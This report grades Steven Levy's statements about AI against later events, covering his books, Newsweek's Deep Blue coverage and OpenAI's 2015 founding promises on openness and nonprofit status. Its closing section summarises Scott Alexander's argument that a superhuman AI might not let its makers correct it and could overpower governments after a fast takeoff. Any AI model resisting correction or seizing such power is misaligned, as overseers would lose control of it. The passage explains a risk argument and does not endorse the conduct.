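# Steven Levy on artificial intelligence: what he expected and what happened

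## Who Steven Levy is and how his claims can be scored

Steven Levy (born 1951) is an American journalist who has written about computers, and the people who build them, since 1982. He is editor at large at *Wired*, the technology magazine, and has published eight books, most of them about the computer industry. The best known is *Hackers* (1984). Later ones cover artificial life, cryptography, the Macintosh, the iPod, Google and Facebook. By 2025 he had also profiled OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, three companies at the centre of the AI industry. Over four decades Levy has said a fair amount about where the computer industry is going, and enough time has passed to compare some of what he said with what happened.

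Levy had a master's degree in literature and wanted to be a rock critic. In Riptide's *Steven Levy*, an interview for an oral history of journalism and digital technology, he recalled that Jane Fonda's film company wanted a magazine story about computer hackers that it could option in advance. *Rolling Stone* gave him the assignment. He had never touched a computer, and he later wrote in *Bookforum* that he had still thought of computers as depersonalizing machines that made war and surveillance more efficient. He expected to meet antisocial recluses, but in California he met people he described as explorers, who were building things and whose outlook reminded him of the student protests of the 1960s.

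The article came out in 1982 and *Hackers* two years later. Levy then wrote columns for *Popular Computing* and *Macworld*, and in 1995 he joined the staff of *Newsweek*, where he was senior editor and chief technology writer. He moved to *Wired* in 2008. In 2014 he started Backchannel, a technology publication on Medium, which *Wired* absorbed in 2017. According to *About*, the biography on his website, engineers have told him they went into AI after reading *Artificial Life* (1992), which is some evidence of the book's reach but not of its accuracy.

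### A partial record

The record scored here lacks four of Levy's pieces most directly about AI, because the research tools blocked access to them. They are the *Wired* essay "The AI Revolution Is On" (2010), the *Wired* feature "What OpenAI Really Wants" (2023), the *Wired* column "It's Time to Believe the AI Hype" (2024), and the Medium original of his 2015 interview with Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind. A repost of the 2010 essay opened before the block, but no verdict relies on it. The rest of his *Wired* and Backchannel work is also missing, except where other writers quote it, and so are his profiles of Microsoft and Anthropic.

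That leaves the publicly available parts of his books and *Newsweek* work, his 2015 questions to OpenAI's founders, and the interviews he gave. The books are only partly available. Project Gutenberg, the free online library, carries *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution. Chapters 1 and 2* (1996), the start of a much longer book.

The missing material is mostly Levy's columns, where a journalist's opinions about the future tend to appear. The record therefore leans towards interviews and books, and it probably understates how often he committed himself in print. His books about hackers and Google are largely histories, and in interviews he answers other people's questions off the cuff, after which an editor trims the answers. Headlines without their articles are not scored, even when they sound like a position, as "It's Time to Believe the AI Hype" does. Editors often write the headlines,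 and a headline alone gives no terms on which to judge a claim.

### Whose prediction is it?

Levy's work contains three kinds of statement that a careless scorer would treat as one. A May 2025 interview in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) contains an example of each.

When the interviewer asked Levy what was coming in the next five to ten years, he replied that in forty years things would be "more unrecognizable to us now" than the present day would be to people in 1985. This is a *forecast* of his own, a statement about the future that events can show to be right or wrong, and it can be scored in 2065.

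In the same answer, he mentioned that people were expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can match or exceed humans at any cognitive task, in two, five, or ten years. This is a *reported forecast*, because Levy is passing on what others think. If no such system exists by 2035, only the people whose views he relayed will have been wrong.

Earlier in the conversation, Levy had said he did not think AI was overhyped. That is a *framing*, a way of presenting a subject that suggests what matters about it without predicting anything specific, so no single event could settle it. Later events can make a framing look wise or foolish, and it is fair to say which, but that judgement is looser than checking a forecast.

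The distinction matters more for Levy than it would for a columnist, because much of his work is access reporting, in which an organisation agrees to let a journalist spend time inside it. For his Anthropic profile he sat in on company meetings and interviewed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, several times. CJR's interviewer raised the standard objection that coverage which isn't openly critical ends up promoting the company's own story, and said she heard it about AI companies in particular. Levy answered that he also talks to outsiders and critics, and that such a piece is meant to record who these people are and how they work, in enough detail for readers on any side of the argument to use.

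This is a defensible view of journalism, and it keeps the reporter's own expectations out of the article. Readers mostly get the founders' forecasts in the founders' words, so a scorer who credited or blamed Levy for predictions executives made to him would be grading the executives. But a reporter decides whom to visit and which claims to print, and one who relayed only the optimists could badly mislead his readers without making a false prediction himself. That failing would show up in the framing, so framings need examining even if they can't be marked right or wrong.

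### Five verdicts, and the trouble with dates

Each forecast gets one of five verdicts:

- **Borne out:** the thing happened substantially as described, and by the date given if there was one.
- **Partly borne out:** the direction was right, but the size, timing or consequences were off.
- **Failed:** the date passed without the event, or something happened that rules the claim out.
- **Not yet due:** the claim is clear enough to check, but its date lies after December 2026.
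- **Too vague to score:** no plausible course of events would count clearly for it or against it.

Claims with either of the last two verdicts earn no points. Scales like this tend to become lenient unless someone checks them. *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*, on Daniel Miessler's blog, began with ten grades, and readers noticed that seven of them meant some form of "right". The revised version has five grades and also gives no points for open predictions.

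One of Levy's older claims, which is not about AI, shows how the verdicts work. In the 1990s he advised newspaper companies about the web, and he recalled in the Riptide interview that he used to tell them 100 million people would be on it. The internet passed that number long ago, so the forecast is borne out. But the evidence that he made it is weak, because it rests on his own memory, some twenty years later, of something he said in a meeting, and people tend to remember the forecasts they got right. A forecast recorded in a dated document deserves more weight.

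The other claim is in the last part of *Hackers*, where Levy considered what would happen when money poured into the hackers' world. The money came, but he told Riptide that he had been too pessimistic, since in his view people like Mark Zuckerberg and Google's founders managed to be billionaires and keep the hacker spirit. By his own account, the claim was partly right. Plenty of people would dispute his reading of Zuckerberg, so any score for the claim depends on who judges what happened.

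Few of his statements about AI are even this easy to score, mainly because he avoids dates. "I don't like to put time frames on it," he told CJR. He went on to say that AGI could arrive in two, five or ten years, that even twenty years would be a flash, that its arrival in forty would still be huge, and that some people argue it will never happen. That is a reasonable thing to say about an uncertain technology, but it is compatible with nearly anything that could happen before 2065. Without a date, a scorer can't mark the claim wrong, because a believer can always answer that the event is on its way.

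Levy's short list of scorable claims is probably not mainly a result of evasion. He gave his reasons in the Riptide interview, which dates from his time running Backchannel, years before ChatGPT. He said that covering technology means trying to hit a target "with a non-linear trajectory". In his view, one can say something general about direction five years out, but not which products will be popular, because some of them will depend on things that only become possible two years from now. Someone who holds that view will talk about directions, leave the timing to others, and make few scorable claims however good his judgement is, so the short list is not evidence for or against him.

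A short list makes the choice of quotations risky. People remember the lines from an old article that now look uncanny or ridiculous, and forget the dull, roughly correct ones. Someone could pick five memorable sentences from a forty-year career to prove that Levy saw everything coming, or that he saw nothing. Cutting a quotation short also misleads. The forty-year remark sounds like a firm prophecy on its own, but much less like one next to his acknowledgement, in the same answer, that people still argue over whether AGI will happen at all.

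### What carries over from Dan Luu's review of Ed Zitron

A 2026 review deals with many of the same problems. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu checked the forecasts of Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster who is among the most widely cited AI sceptics. A list of Zitron's failed predictions on a Reddit forum of AI enthusiasts prompted the review. Luu couldn't tell whether the list's author had chosen the items fairly.

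One item was plainly unfair. According to the list, Zitron had predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the original post and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a great deal more money, and OpenAI did raise the money.

So Luu made his own selection of Zitron's predictions. In an earlier review of futurists, he had taken his subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing them himself, and had read whole books until the author began to repeat himself. Zitron repeats himself so much that this rule would have ended the review after a few predictions. Luu instead asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, without favouring right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He sometimes decided that ChatGPT had misread a post, generally where its reading would have made Zitron wrong. He excluded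 unfalsifiable claims and claims that were true whatever happened, and scored only those that had already resolved.

The OpenAI prediction did not meet the second of those criteria. A company that is losing money has to find more or go under, so the forecast could hardly fail. Luu drops such predictions partly because they distort the average score. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting, takes the probability a forecaster gave, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, squares the result and averages over all the forecasts. A perfect score is zero. Somebody who makes ten predictions at 99.99% confidence and gets five wrong scores about 0.5, which is very bad. If the same person adds 990 safe truisms at the same confidence, the average falls to about 0.005, which looks excellent even though nobody learned anything from the added predictions.

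Luu also judged the reasoning, since a forecaster can be right by luck or wrong despite sound reasoning. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue then rose 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and 30% in the first half of 2026. Someone could still argue that the decline will come later, so Luu examined Zitron's argument. It relied on an outside estimate of falling Facebook use, which conflicted with most other estimates and with the trend in Meta's own figures.

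Much of this applies to Levy. This report can go back to his original wording, drop the truisms, wait for a claim to come due, and ask why he believed it. Luu's selection method works badly here because he could draw on a commentator's whole public output, while Levy's most relevant articles are missing. The nearest substitute is to take every forward-looking remark about AI in whatever can be read, including the boring ones, and to avoid turning the result into a percentage. Such percentages can differ widely for the same predictions. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cite an accuracy of 86% for his, but Luu checked them and got 7%.

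The other difference is temperament. Zitron makes assertions, usually forceful ones, and Luu could hold his confidence against him. For example, Zitron said that Google's chief executive should lose his job for forecasting 500 million users of its Gemini chatbot, which went on to reach 750 million. Levy mostly asks questions. Both men are wary of dating their predictions, but the resemblance is slight. Luu noticed that Zitron made fewer dated predictions after announcing that it wasn't "super useful to attach things to time", and wondered whether a run of misses had put him off. Levy was already cautious about dates in the Riptide interview, and the readable record shows no string of failed deadlines before it.

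Luu says he has no particular stake in AI companies beyond index funds and some small early investments, and that he failed one job interview at an AI lab. He is nearly certain that his post contains errors, and he has already corrected one about which OpenAI model a prediction referred to.

### Levy's seat at the Authors Guild

Levy has a potential conflict of interest because he sits on the council of the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation that is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, two of the companies he covers. Members re-elected him for a three-year term on March 6, 2025 (Authors Guild, 2025). The Guild and more than a dozen authors first sued on September 19, 2023 (Authors Guild, 2026). They allege that the two companies pirated books and copied them to train AI models.

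When CJR asked about publishers' licensing deals with AI companies, Levy volunteered that he "didn't vote when it came time to put our hands up", because he writes about these companies. He still gave an opinion on the issue, saying that money ultimately has to change hands and that companies planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres should be able to find some billions for the data.

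Levy abstained from the decision to sue OpenAI and Microsoft, but as the author of eight books he still has an interest in the dispute. That interest extends to other AI companies. The Authors Guild's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the Guild advised the authors' lawyers on the $1.5 billion settlement with Anthropic, though it had no part in bringing that case. The settlement is worth roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. Levy's interest as an author might make him harsher on AI companies, but he also depends on their goodwill for access, which gives him a reason to be gentler. The interviews don't show which influence is stronger, so this is one more reason to check his claims against events rather than his presumed sympathies.

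Levy was also asked whether the lawsuit would succeed, and he called it "a jump ball". If that means even odds, his Brier score will be 0.25 whoever wins, so the result can't help or hurt his record. In September 2026, both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. In its annual report, the Guild had predicted a decision on fair use, the companies' main defence, no earlier than late 2026 or early 2027.

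## How his books and Newsweek coverage presented AI, 1984 to 2011

### *Hackers* (1984)

Levy introduces artificial intelligence in *Hackers* in his account of the spring of 1959, when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) first let freshmen take a programming course. John McCarthy, the mathematician who gave the field its name, taught the course. He had begun a program to play chess on MIT's IBM 704, a room-sized computer. Levy writes that most people at MIT found the idea of a smart computer ridiculous, and that critics of AI attributed the chess project to "boneheaded optimism". When McCarthy turned to designing a programming language, a student named Alan Kotok and his friends from the model railroad club took over the chess program.

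In Levy's account, McCarthy or his colleague Marvin Minsky would usually wonder aloud whether a computer could do something, and the hackers would build it if it interested them. The hackers loved the machine itself, and Kirkus Reviews observed in 1984 that this is why the two professors stay shadowy in the book. *Hackers* is therefore a better source on what it was like to program for an AI laboratory than on what the laboratory's founders expected AI to become.

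Levy describes the chess program without exaggeration. In one of its first real games, it opened respectably but was close to being checkmated after about eight exchanges. After a long pause, it illegally moved a pawn two squares forward, over another piece. The program had a bug, though Levy jokes that it might have been working out a new way to win. He allows that the computer was "thinking" during the pause, if thinking includes mechanically considering moves, scoring them by preset rules and rejecting most of them.

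Levy comes closest to a forecast just afterwards, when he writes that professors at other universities were announcing that computers would never beat a human being at chess, and that "Hackers knew better." If he meant that a computer could beat some human players, that had already happened. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, Kotok's program could beat amateurs by 1962, and by 1967 another MIT programmer, Richard Greenblatt, had a much stronger one. Whether a computer would ever beat the best player in the world was still disputed. According to the museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts could not agree on this at a computing conference in 1984, the year *Hackers* came out.

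It did happen, in 1997. Levy attributed this confident forecast to the hackers, although he plainly took their side.

He took it again in January 1985, as a guest on The Famous Computer Cafe (1985), a radio show about personal computers. He said a think-tank researcher had claimed that no computer would ever play chess well enough to beat a ten-year-old. Greenblatt took offence, had a program running within a week, and improved it until it beat the researcher in a public match.

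In both stories, somebody says "never" and a programmer proves him wrong. That framing held up for computer chess, but it leaves out how long the proof could take. A computer didn't defeat a world champion until thirty-eight years after McCarthy's course. Readers who learned from *Hackers* to distrust claims that something would never happen would have learned little about when to distrust predictions that it would happen soon.

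The chapter on the hackers' ethic ends with a bigger promise, that everyone would benefit from "thinking computers in an intellectually automated world". Levy presents this as the hackers' dream and gives no date or measure, so it is too vague to score.

The list of characters in *Hackers* introduces Richard Stallman, a programmer at the AI laboratory, as "The Last of the Hackers". The book's entry in the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, says a similar phrase from the book was "thankfully" "quite misleading". If the label is read as a forecast that hacker culture would end with Stallman, it was wrong, but it concerned the laboratory's people, not what machines would be able to do.

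### *Artificial Life* (1992)

Levy's next book on the subject was about researchers who wanted lifelike behaviour from computers without programming that behaviour directly. They traced their field to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1940s imagined a machine floating in a pond of spare parts. The machine would read instructions from a tape, build a copy of itself from the parts and copy the tape. A blog post of about 2002, *The death of artificial life*, quotes Levy's view that this mattered because von Neumann had realised that emulating biology would be "the key to powerful artificial systems".

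The field's central claim was that complicated group behaviour can come from individuals following simple rules. For example, researchers at the Free University in Brussels simulated foraging ants. Each ant wanders at random. If it finds food, it leaves scent on its trail, and any ant that comes across the scent tends to follow it.

Suppose two paths connect the nest to some food, and a round trip takes ten minutes on one and twenty on the other. The first ants choose by chance. In an hour, an ant on the short path makes six round trips and an ant on the long path makes three, so the short path collects twice as much scent. More of the next ants therefore take it, and they add still more scent. Before long most of the colony is using the short path, although no ant has compared the two and none is in charge. Programmers later put the method to practical use. Erik Bonabeau and Marco Dorigo,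 for example, applied it to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities.

In the book's most striking experiment, which added evolution, the University of Delaware biologist Thomas Ray released a self-copying program called Ancestor into a protected part of his computer's memory. The Christian Science Monitor's *Virtual \`Life' Evolves in the Lab* (1992) reports that within hours the memory held new kinds of program that Ray had not written, including some that preyed on others. He concluded that "virtual life is out there", waiting for people to build places where it could evolve.

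Levy partly agreed with him. According to the Monitor's summary, Levy argued that computer viruses such as Brain and Friday the 13th were already "quasi-life forms", on the border between living and inanimate, as biological viruses are. Whether they qualify depends on how one defines life.

Most of the forecasts came from the scientists. The Kirkus review of *Artificial Life* (1992) lists robot servants, cheap planetary explorers, nearly immortal bodies for our descendants and, in the view of some researchers, a species to succeed our own. The forecast about explorers partly came true, since the software of the Sojourner rover, which drove on Mars in 1997, included ideas from Rodney Brooks's group at MIT. Brooks built insect-like robots that had no detailed internal model of the world and followed simple rules, such as turning when they met an obstacle. Kirkus also mentions tiny "bugs" that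 would swarm out of a vacuum cleaner, collect the dirt under the sofa and carry it back. Robot vacuum cleaners are now common, but they work alone. The forecasts of nearly immortal bodies and a successor species had no dates.

The boldest prediction came from John Conway, who invented the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. He told Levy that on a large enough board, living things would evolve, fight over territory and eventually write PhD theses. No failed run could disprove this, because the board might have been too small.

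Penguin Random House's blurb for *Artificial Life* went further than Levy did, suggesting that one of the book's digital life forms "may turn out to be our best weapon" against AIDS. Antiviral drugs took that role instead. It would be unfair to hold Levy to the claim, since it is marketing copy.

Ten years after the book appeared, the field was marginal again. *The death of artificial life* gives a reason: researchers had produced good simulations of growth, evolution, flocking and other processes separately, but had made little progress in combining them. Ray had moved on to studying genomes. The field's techniques were more successful than its larger ambition, especially genetic algorithms, which combine the instructions of successful programs into new ones. The Monitor reported that 99 percent of the offspring failed to work, but after thousands of generations some outperformed programs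 people had written.

Levy's remark about von Neumann is the closest he comes in this book to making his own forecast about machine intelligence. By choosing the word "realized", he endorsed the idea that copying biology would lead to powerful systems. That idea seems to have been partly borne out. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, loosely modelled on brain cells, and like Ray's programs they have abilities that nobody wrote in by hand. But they get those abilities from training on enormous amounts of data, mostly produced by people, and not from reproducing and competing as Ray's programs did. A stricter judge could say that this hardly counts as emulating biology.

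### *Newsweek* and Deep Blue (1997)

Levy was on the staff of *Newsweek* in 1997, when the magazine ran the cover line "The Brain's Last Stand" for a rematch between Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, and Deep Blue, a computer IBM had built to beat him. Critics of the cover line complained about the press without mentioning Levy, so the safest reading is that the framing was the magazine's.

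Kasparov had won the previous year's match 4–2, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, and most experts expected a similar result. He won the opening game on May 3. Deep Blue won the next day, and the next three games were draws. In the sixth game, on May 11, Kasparov made a mistake on his seventh move and resigned on the nineteenth, losing the match 3½–2½.

Deep Blue chose its moves by working through possible sequences of moves and replies, many moves ahead. It scored the position at the end of each sequence, based on factors such as which pieces each side had left and how well placed they were. It then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each player would choose the move that was best for them. Suppose one move can lead to positions worth +5 or −3 to the machine, depending on the opponent's reply, and another can lead to +1 or +2. The opponent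 would answer the first move with the reply that leads to −3, so the machine plays the second, which guarantees at least +1.

Popular accounts sometimes missed this. The Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), an alarmed essay on the match, described the machine as simply picking the highest-scoring outcome, which in this example would be the losing choice.

The essay was right about the scale. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes it typically had for a move. Hsu, who designed its custom chess chips, reports in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that the machine used 480 of them. Besides speed, Hoane and Hsu (2001), two of Deep Blue's builders, credit a complex scoring function, a database of grandmaster games and search extensions, which made the machine look further ahead along certain lines.

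The second game showed the strengths and limits of this method. Deep Blue passed up an obvious queen move that would have won material and played a quiet bishop move instead, which so impressed Kasparov that he hinted at human help. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, attributed the move to ordinary search. The machine had spent about 15 minutes on it, five times its usual allowance, and the lines it needed to examine were within its search range. Later in the game, Deep Blue allowed a drawing line that ran slightly deeper than it could search. Kasparov also missed the draw and resigned.

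None of this ability was useful outside chess. The game has a short, complete set of rules, both players can see the whole board, and a computer can work out exactly what position follows from any move. Most problems people face have none of these features. A program that had to read a letter or cross a street would have no list of legal moves to search, and a function that scores pawns and bishops couldn't measure how well it was doing. Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, told an audience at the match that Deep Blue was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way".

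Computer scientists mostly disliked the cover's framing. Schaeffer and Plaat, who worked on game-playing programs, cited *Newsweek*'s headline as typical of press coverage that had created the "false image of a technological monster". Beating the champion was a milestone, they wrote, but a small one compared with the real-world problems AI researchers were trying to solve. They saw Kasparov's defeat as a triumph for the people who had built the machine. They also doubted that Deep Blue was the better player, because they thought Kasparov had played better chess and wasted his chances.

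McCarthy, who had started MIT's chess program, was even less enthusiastic. In *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), he called the match the end of a 22-year engineering effort and "a major sporting event". He had wanted researchers to use chess as geneticists use fruit flies, as a simple case from which to learn general principles. But he suspected that big companies found computer chess easier to justify as publicity than as research. IBM, which retired the machine after the match, estimated that it had received $500 million worth of free publicity.

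The experts' forecasts were no better than the headline. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, had told his students in 1996 that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans, and he admitted his mistake in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997). Lake (1997), writing in a University of Alberta newspaper, replied to the cover that this was not the brain's last stand. He said computers were far from "reading and understanding this article", and doubted that he would live to see a machine like HAL, the talking computer in *2001*. He was right about Deep Blue, but language models now handle his article easily. Even *Be Afraid* said that more general intelligence might take decades.

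This report does not judge the cover right or wrong as a framing. If it was a forecast about chess, it was early. Kasparov drew two serious matches against commercial programs in 2003, and he recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) that only later could a $50 program crush most grandmasters. If the cover was instead a forecast about the brain, it focused on the wrong machine. Kasparov wrote that Deep Blue was "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent". The systems that later learned to write and reason were not developed from it.

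### *In the Plex* (2011)

There is also no verdict on what Levy wrote about Google's AI ambitions in his history of the company, because the available sources include none of the book's text.

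## What OpenAI's founders told Levy in 2015, and what became of it

When OpenAI launched on December 11, 2015, Levy interviewed its two co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX. Altman was then at the startup accelerator Y Combinator and is now OpenAI's chief executive. The full interview was not available for this report, so the scores below are based only on its central exchange, which the blogger Scott Alexander quoted six days after the launch in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*

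In the extract, Levy reports four forecasts that are Musk's and Altman's, not his own. Two were also promises, because the founders would decide whether OpenAI gave away its work and whether it took on shareholders.

### Surpassing human intelligence

Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence, and Altman said he expected it to. This went further than the launch announcement, in which OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI would "in the extreme case" reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task, and that the timing was hard to predict.

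This was not a safe claim in 2015 either. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* said that researchers would probably need much more than deep learning, the method behind the recent progress, to reach "even toddler-like levels of intelligence". Its writer had just spent a week at the field's biggest technical conference.

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026, with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had reported that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Very few people can do that. But according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI claimed that Astra "meaningfully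 approximates" AGI, which is a weaker claim than saying it surpasses people at everything.

The forecast is partly borne out. Altman gave no date, so the verdict can improve but can hardly get worse.

### Open to everyone

Altman told Levy that the technology would be open source, and that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Fortune (2015) also reported that OpenAI would make any advances public.

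The announcement itself was more careful. OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the original press release, which said OpenAI wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The copy on OpenAI's website today lacks the word "safely".

In private, Altman had already planned for exceptions. Musk's later lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. In June 2015 Altman told Musk that they would have an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source and what not to. In November he proposed bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The "anything" he promised Levy three weeks later went further than those bylaws would have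 allowed, though perhaps he was speaking loosely.

The retreat from openness began almost at once. On January 2, 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to the other founders that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. He said everyone should benefit from the results, but it was fine not to share the science. He still favoured sharing everything for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

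OpenAI's work after that was mostly closed. After GPT-2 in 2019, it released no open-weight language model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) until August 2025, when it published gpt-oss in two sizes. *The Re-Opening of OpenAI* reports that people may use and modify these models freely. Altman told Fortune (2025) that the aim was to put AI in the hands of as many people as possible. His chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had given a more commercial reason in a statement that Willison (2025) reposted: customers wanted to adapt models and run them on their own machines. None of the nine releases OpenAI lists from July to early November 2026 is an open-weight model.

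OpenAI sells access to its strongest models instead. The Xinhua reporter 吴 (2026), in *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra's standard price for developers is $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $50 per million output tokens.

OpenAI (2024) argued that its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". It took "open" to mean that the benefits reach everybody, and pointed to a free version of its product that hundreds of millions of people used. This fits part of what Altman told Levy, which was that everyone would be able to use the technology. But Altman also said that anything OpenAI developed would be open source, so the forecast failed.

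### No shareholders

The third claim was that OpenAI's legal form would protect its purpose. Altman contrasted OpenAI with Google, saying that OpenAI could focus on what was best for humanity rather than on enriching shareholders because it was not a for-profit company. On an early, undated version of its website, OpenAI described a staff of 60 who worked on the mission "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain".

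Musk had told Altman a few weeks earlier, in an email of November 20, 2015, that OpenAI's structure didn't "seem optimal" and that an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI eventually adopted a structure close to that.

Money was the main reason, according to OpenAI. At the launch, the funders committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years. But OpenAI says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. By early 2017 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. They and Musk agreed to create a for-profit company, but he wanted majority ownership and the chief executive's job. The others refused, and he left in February 2018. This is one side's account, which OpenAI published while Musk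 was suing it.

OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and capped investors' profits, but it has since dropped the caps. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement in place since October 2025. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it, Microsoft owns about 27%, and current and former employees and investors own the remaining 47%.

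The Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can replace them, a power no ordinary minority shareholder has. But at the time of the change, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also going to sit on the company's board, so the Foundation's oversight would be largely in the hands of people who were also running the business. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the company as "technically" under the nonprofit's control, and reports that in June 2026 OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, filed preliminary papers that would let it sell shares to the public.

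Musk asked a federal court in Oakland to find that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations.

The jury never got that far because it decided that Musk had sued too late. It reached that verdict on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, and the judge agreed, according to Fortune (2026). The law gave Musk three years to sue, and much of the case depended on when that period began. Daily Journal reports that OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit dated from 2019. Musk said that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known of it, until 2023, when a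 $10 billion investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to remove the profit caps. After the verdict, he said on social media that he would appeal, PBS reported.

Musk's other lawsuits concern competition, not the founding promises. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a claim by his AI company, xAI, that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports. In an antitrust case, Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market. Apple settled in September. The case is due before a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, in March 2027, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

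Altman's forecast failed, regardless of any court ruling. He told Levy that OpenAI could stay on course because it had no shareholders to enrich, but it now has shareholders. It may still serve its mission, but it would have to do so without the safeguard he described. His stated aim hasn't changed. With the June filing, he published a long post arguing that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a few companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

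### Many AIs against one Dr. Evil

Levy's best-known question in the interview was whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil and used what it released. Musk called it an excellent question and said the founders had debated it quite a bit.

Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the few who aren't, and he thought a great many AIs would likewise work to stop the occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Brockman gave a *Wired* fact-checker much the same answer in March 2016, but added a condition that Altman hadn't mentioned to Levy. He wrote that many agents could keep a bad actor in check if they had "about the same capabilities".

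The analogy also holds only if defence is roughly as easy as attack, which it often isn't in computer security. An attacker has to find just one unfixed flaw, while defenders have to find the flaws first, write the repairs and get everyone to install them. If both sides receive the same powerful model at the same time, attackers can exploit flaws in the first week before the repairs are in place, even if defenders far outnumber them.

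OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests that it sees the problem this way. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), the company wrote that capable models could both strengthen defences and enable attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale". It first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations so they could repair weaknesses before others got access, and it kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. This policy keeps Altman's idea that many defenders can contain an attacker, but gives up equal access. OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits will stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own defences.

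One part of Altman's picture matches 2026: no single AI is far ahead of the rest, and OpenAI competes closely with Anthropic and Google. His claim that many AIs will restrain a determined bad actor is too vague to score. He predicted no particular event and allowed for occasional bad actors, so neither a successful attack nor a year without one would settle whether he was right.

### Scott Alexander's objection

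Alexander thought that Levy and the founders were arguing over who would use a superhuman AI without first asking whether anyone could control it. If Dr. Evil ever managed to use one, Alexander wrote, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because it would mean that somebody could control it.

Alexander had two reasons for doubting that anyone could. The first was that programs rarely do what their programmers want the first time and have to be fixed afterwards. When Google Maps sends a driver towards a cliff, Google can patch it, but an AI more powerful than its makers might not let them do the same. The second was that AI might improve very quickly, in a "hard takeoff" from the level of a cow to far beyond the human level in about a month. Tests on the cow-level system would then reveal little about how the later one would behave.

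He replaced Dr. Evil with a different villain. Dr. Good understands the danger and tests his AI for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral wishes nobody harm, but he wants to finish first and skips testing, which makes him faster. The only hope is that the best researchers all work for Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral will download them and switch on his own AI, so openness lets the most careless developer in the world determine how soon that happens.

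Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI progressed slowly and was easy to control, because the main question would then be who owned the AIs. But he didn't think the dangers in that case were bad enough to justify the gamble. He expected a government to break up or regulate an AI monopoly, as governments had done with other powerful companies. An AI could avoid this only by overpowering the government before the government had time to react, which would require a fast takeoff. If that AI also obeyed its owner, Dr. Evil would be a real threat, and OpenAI shouldn't be giving him its research.

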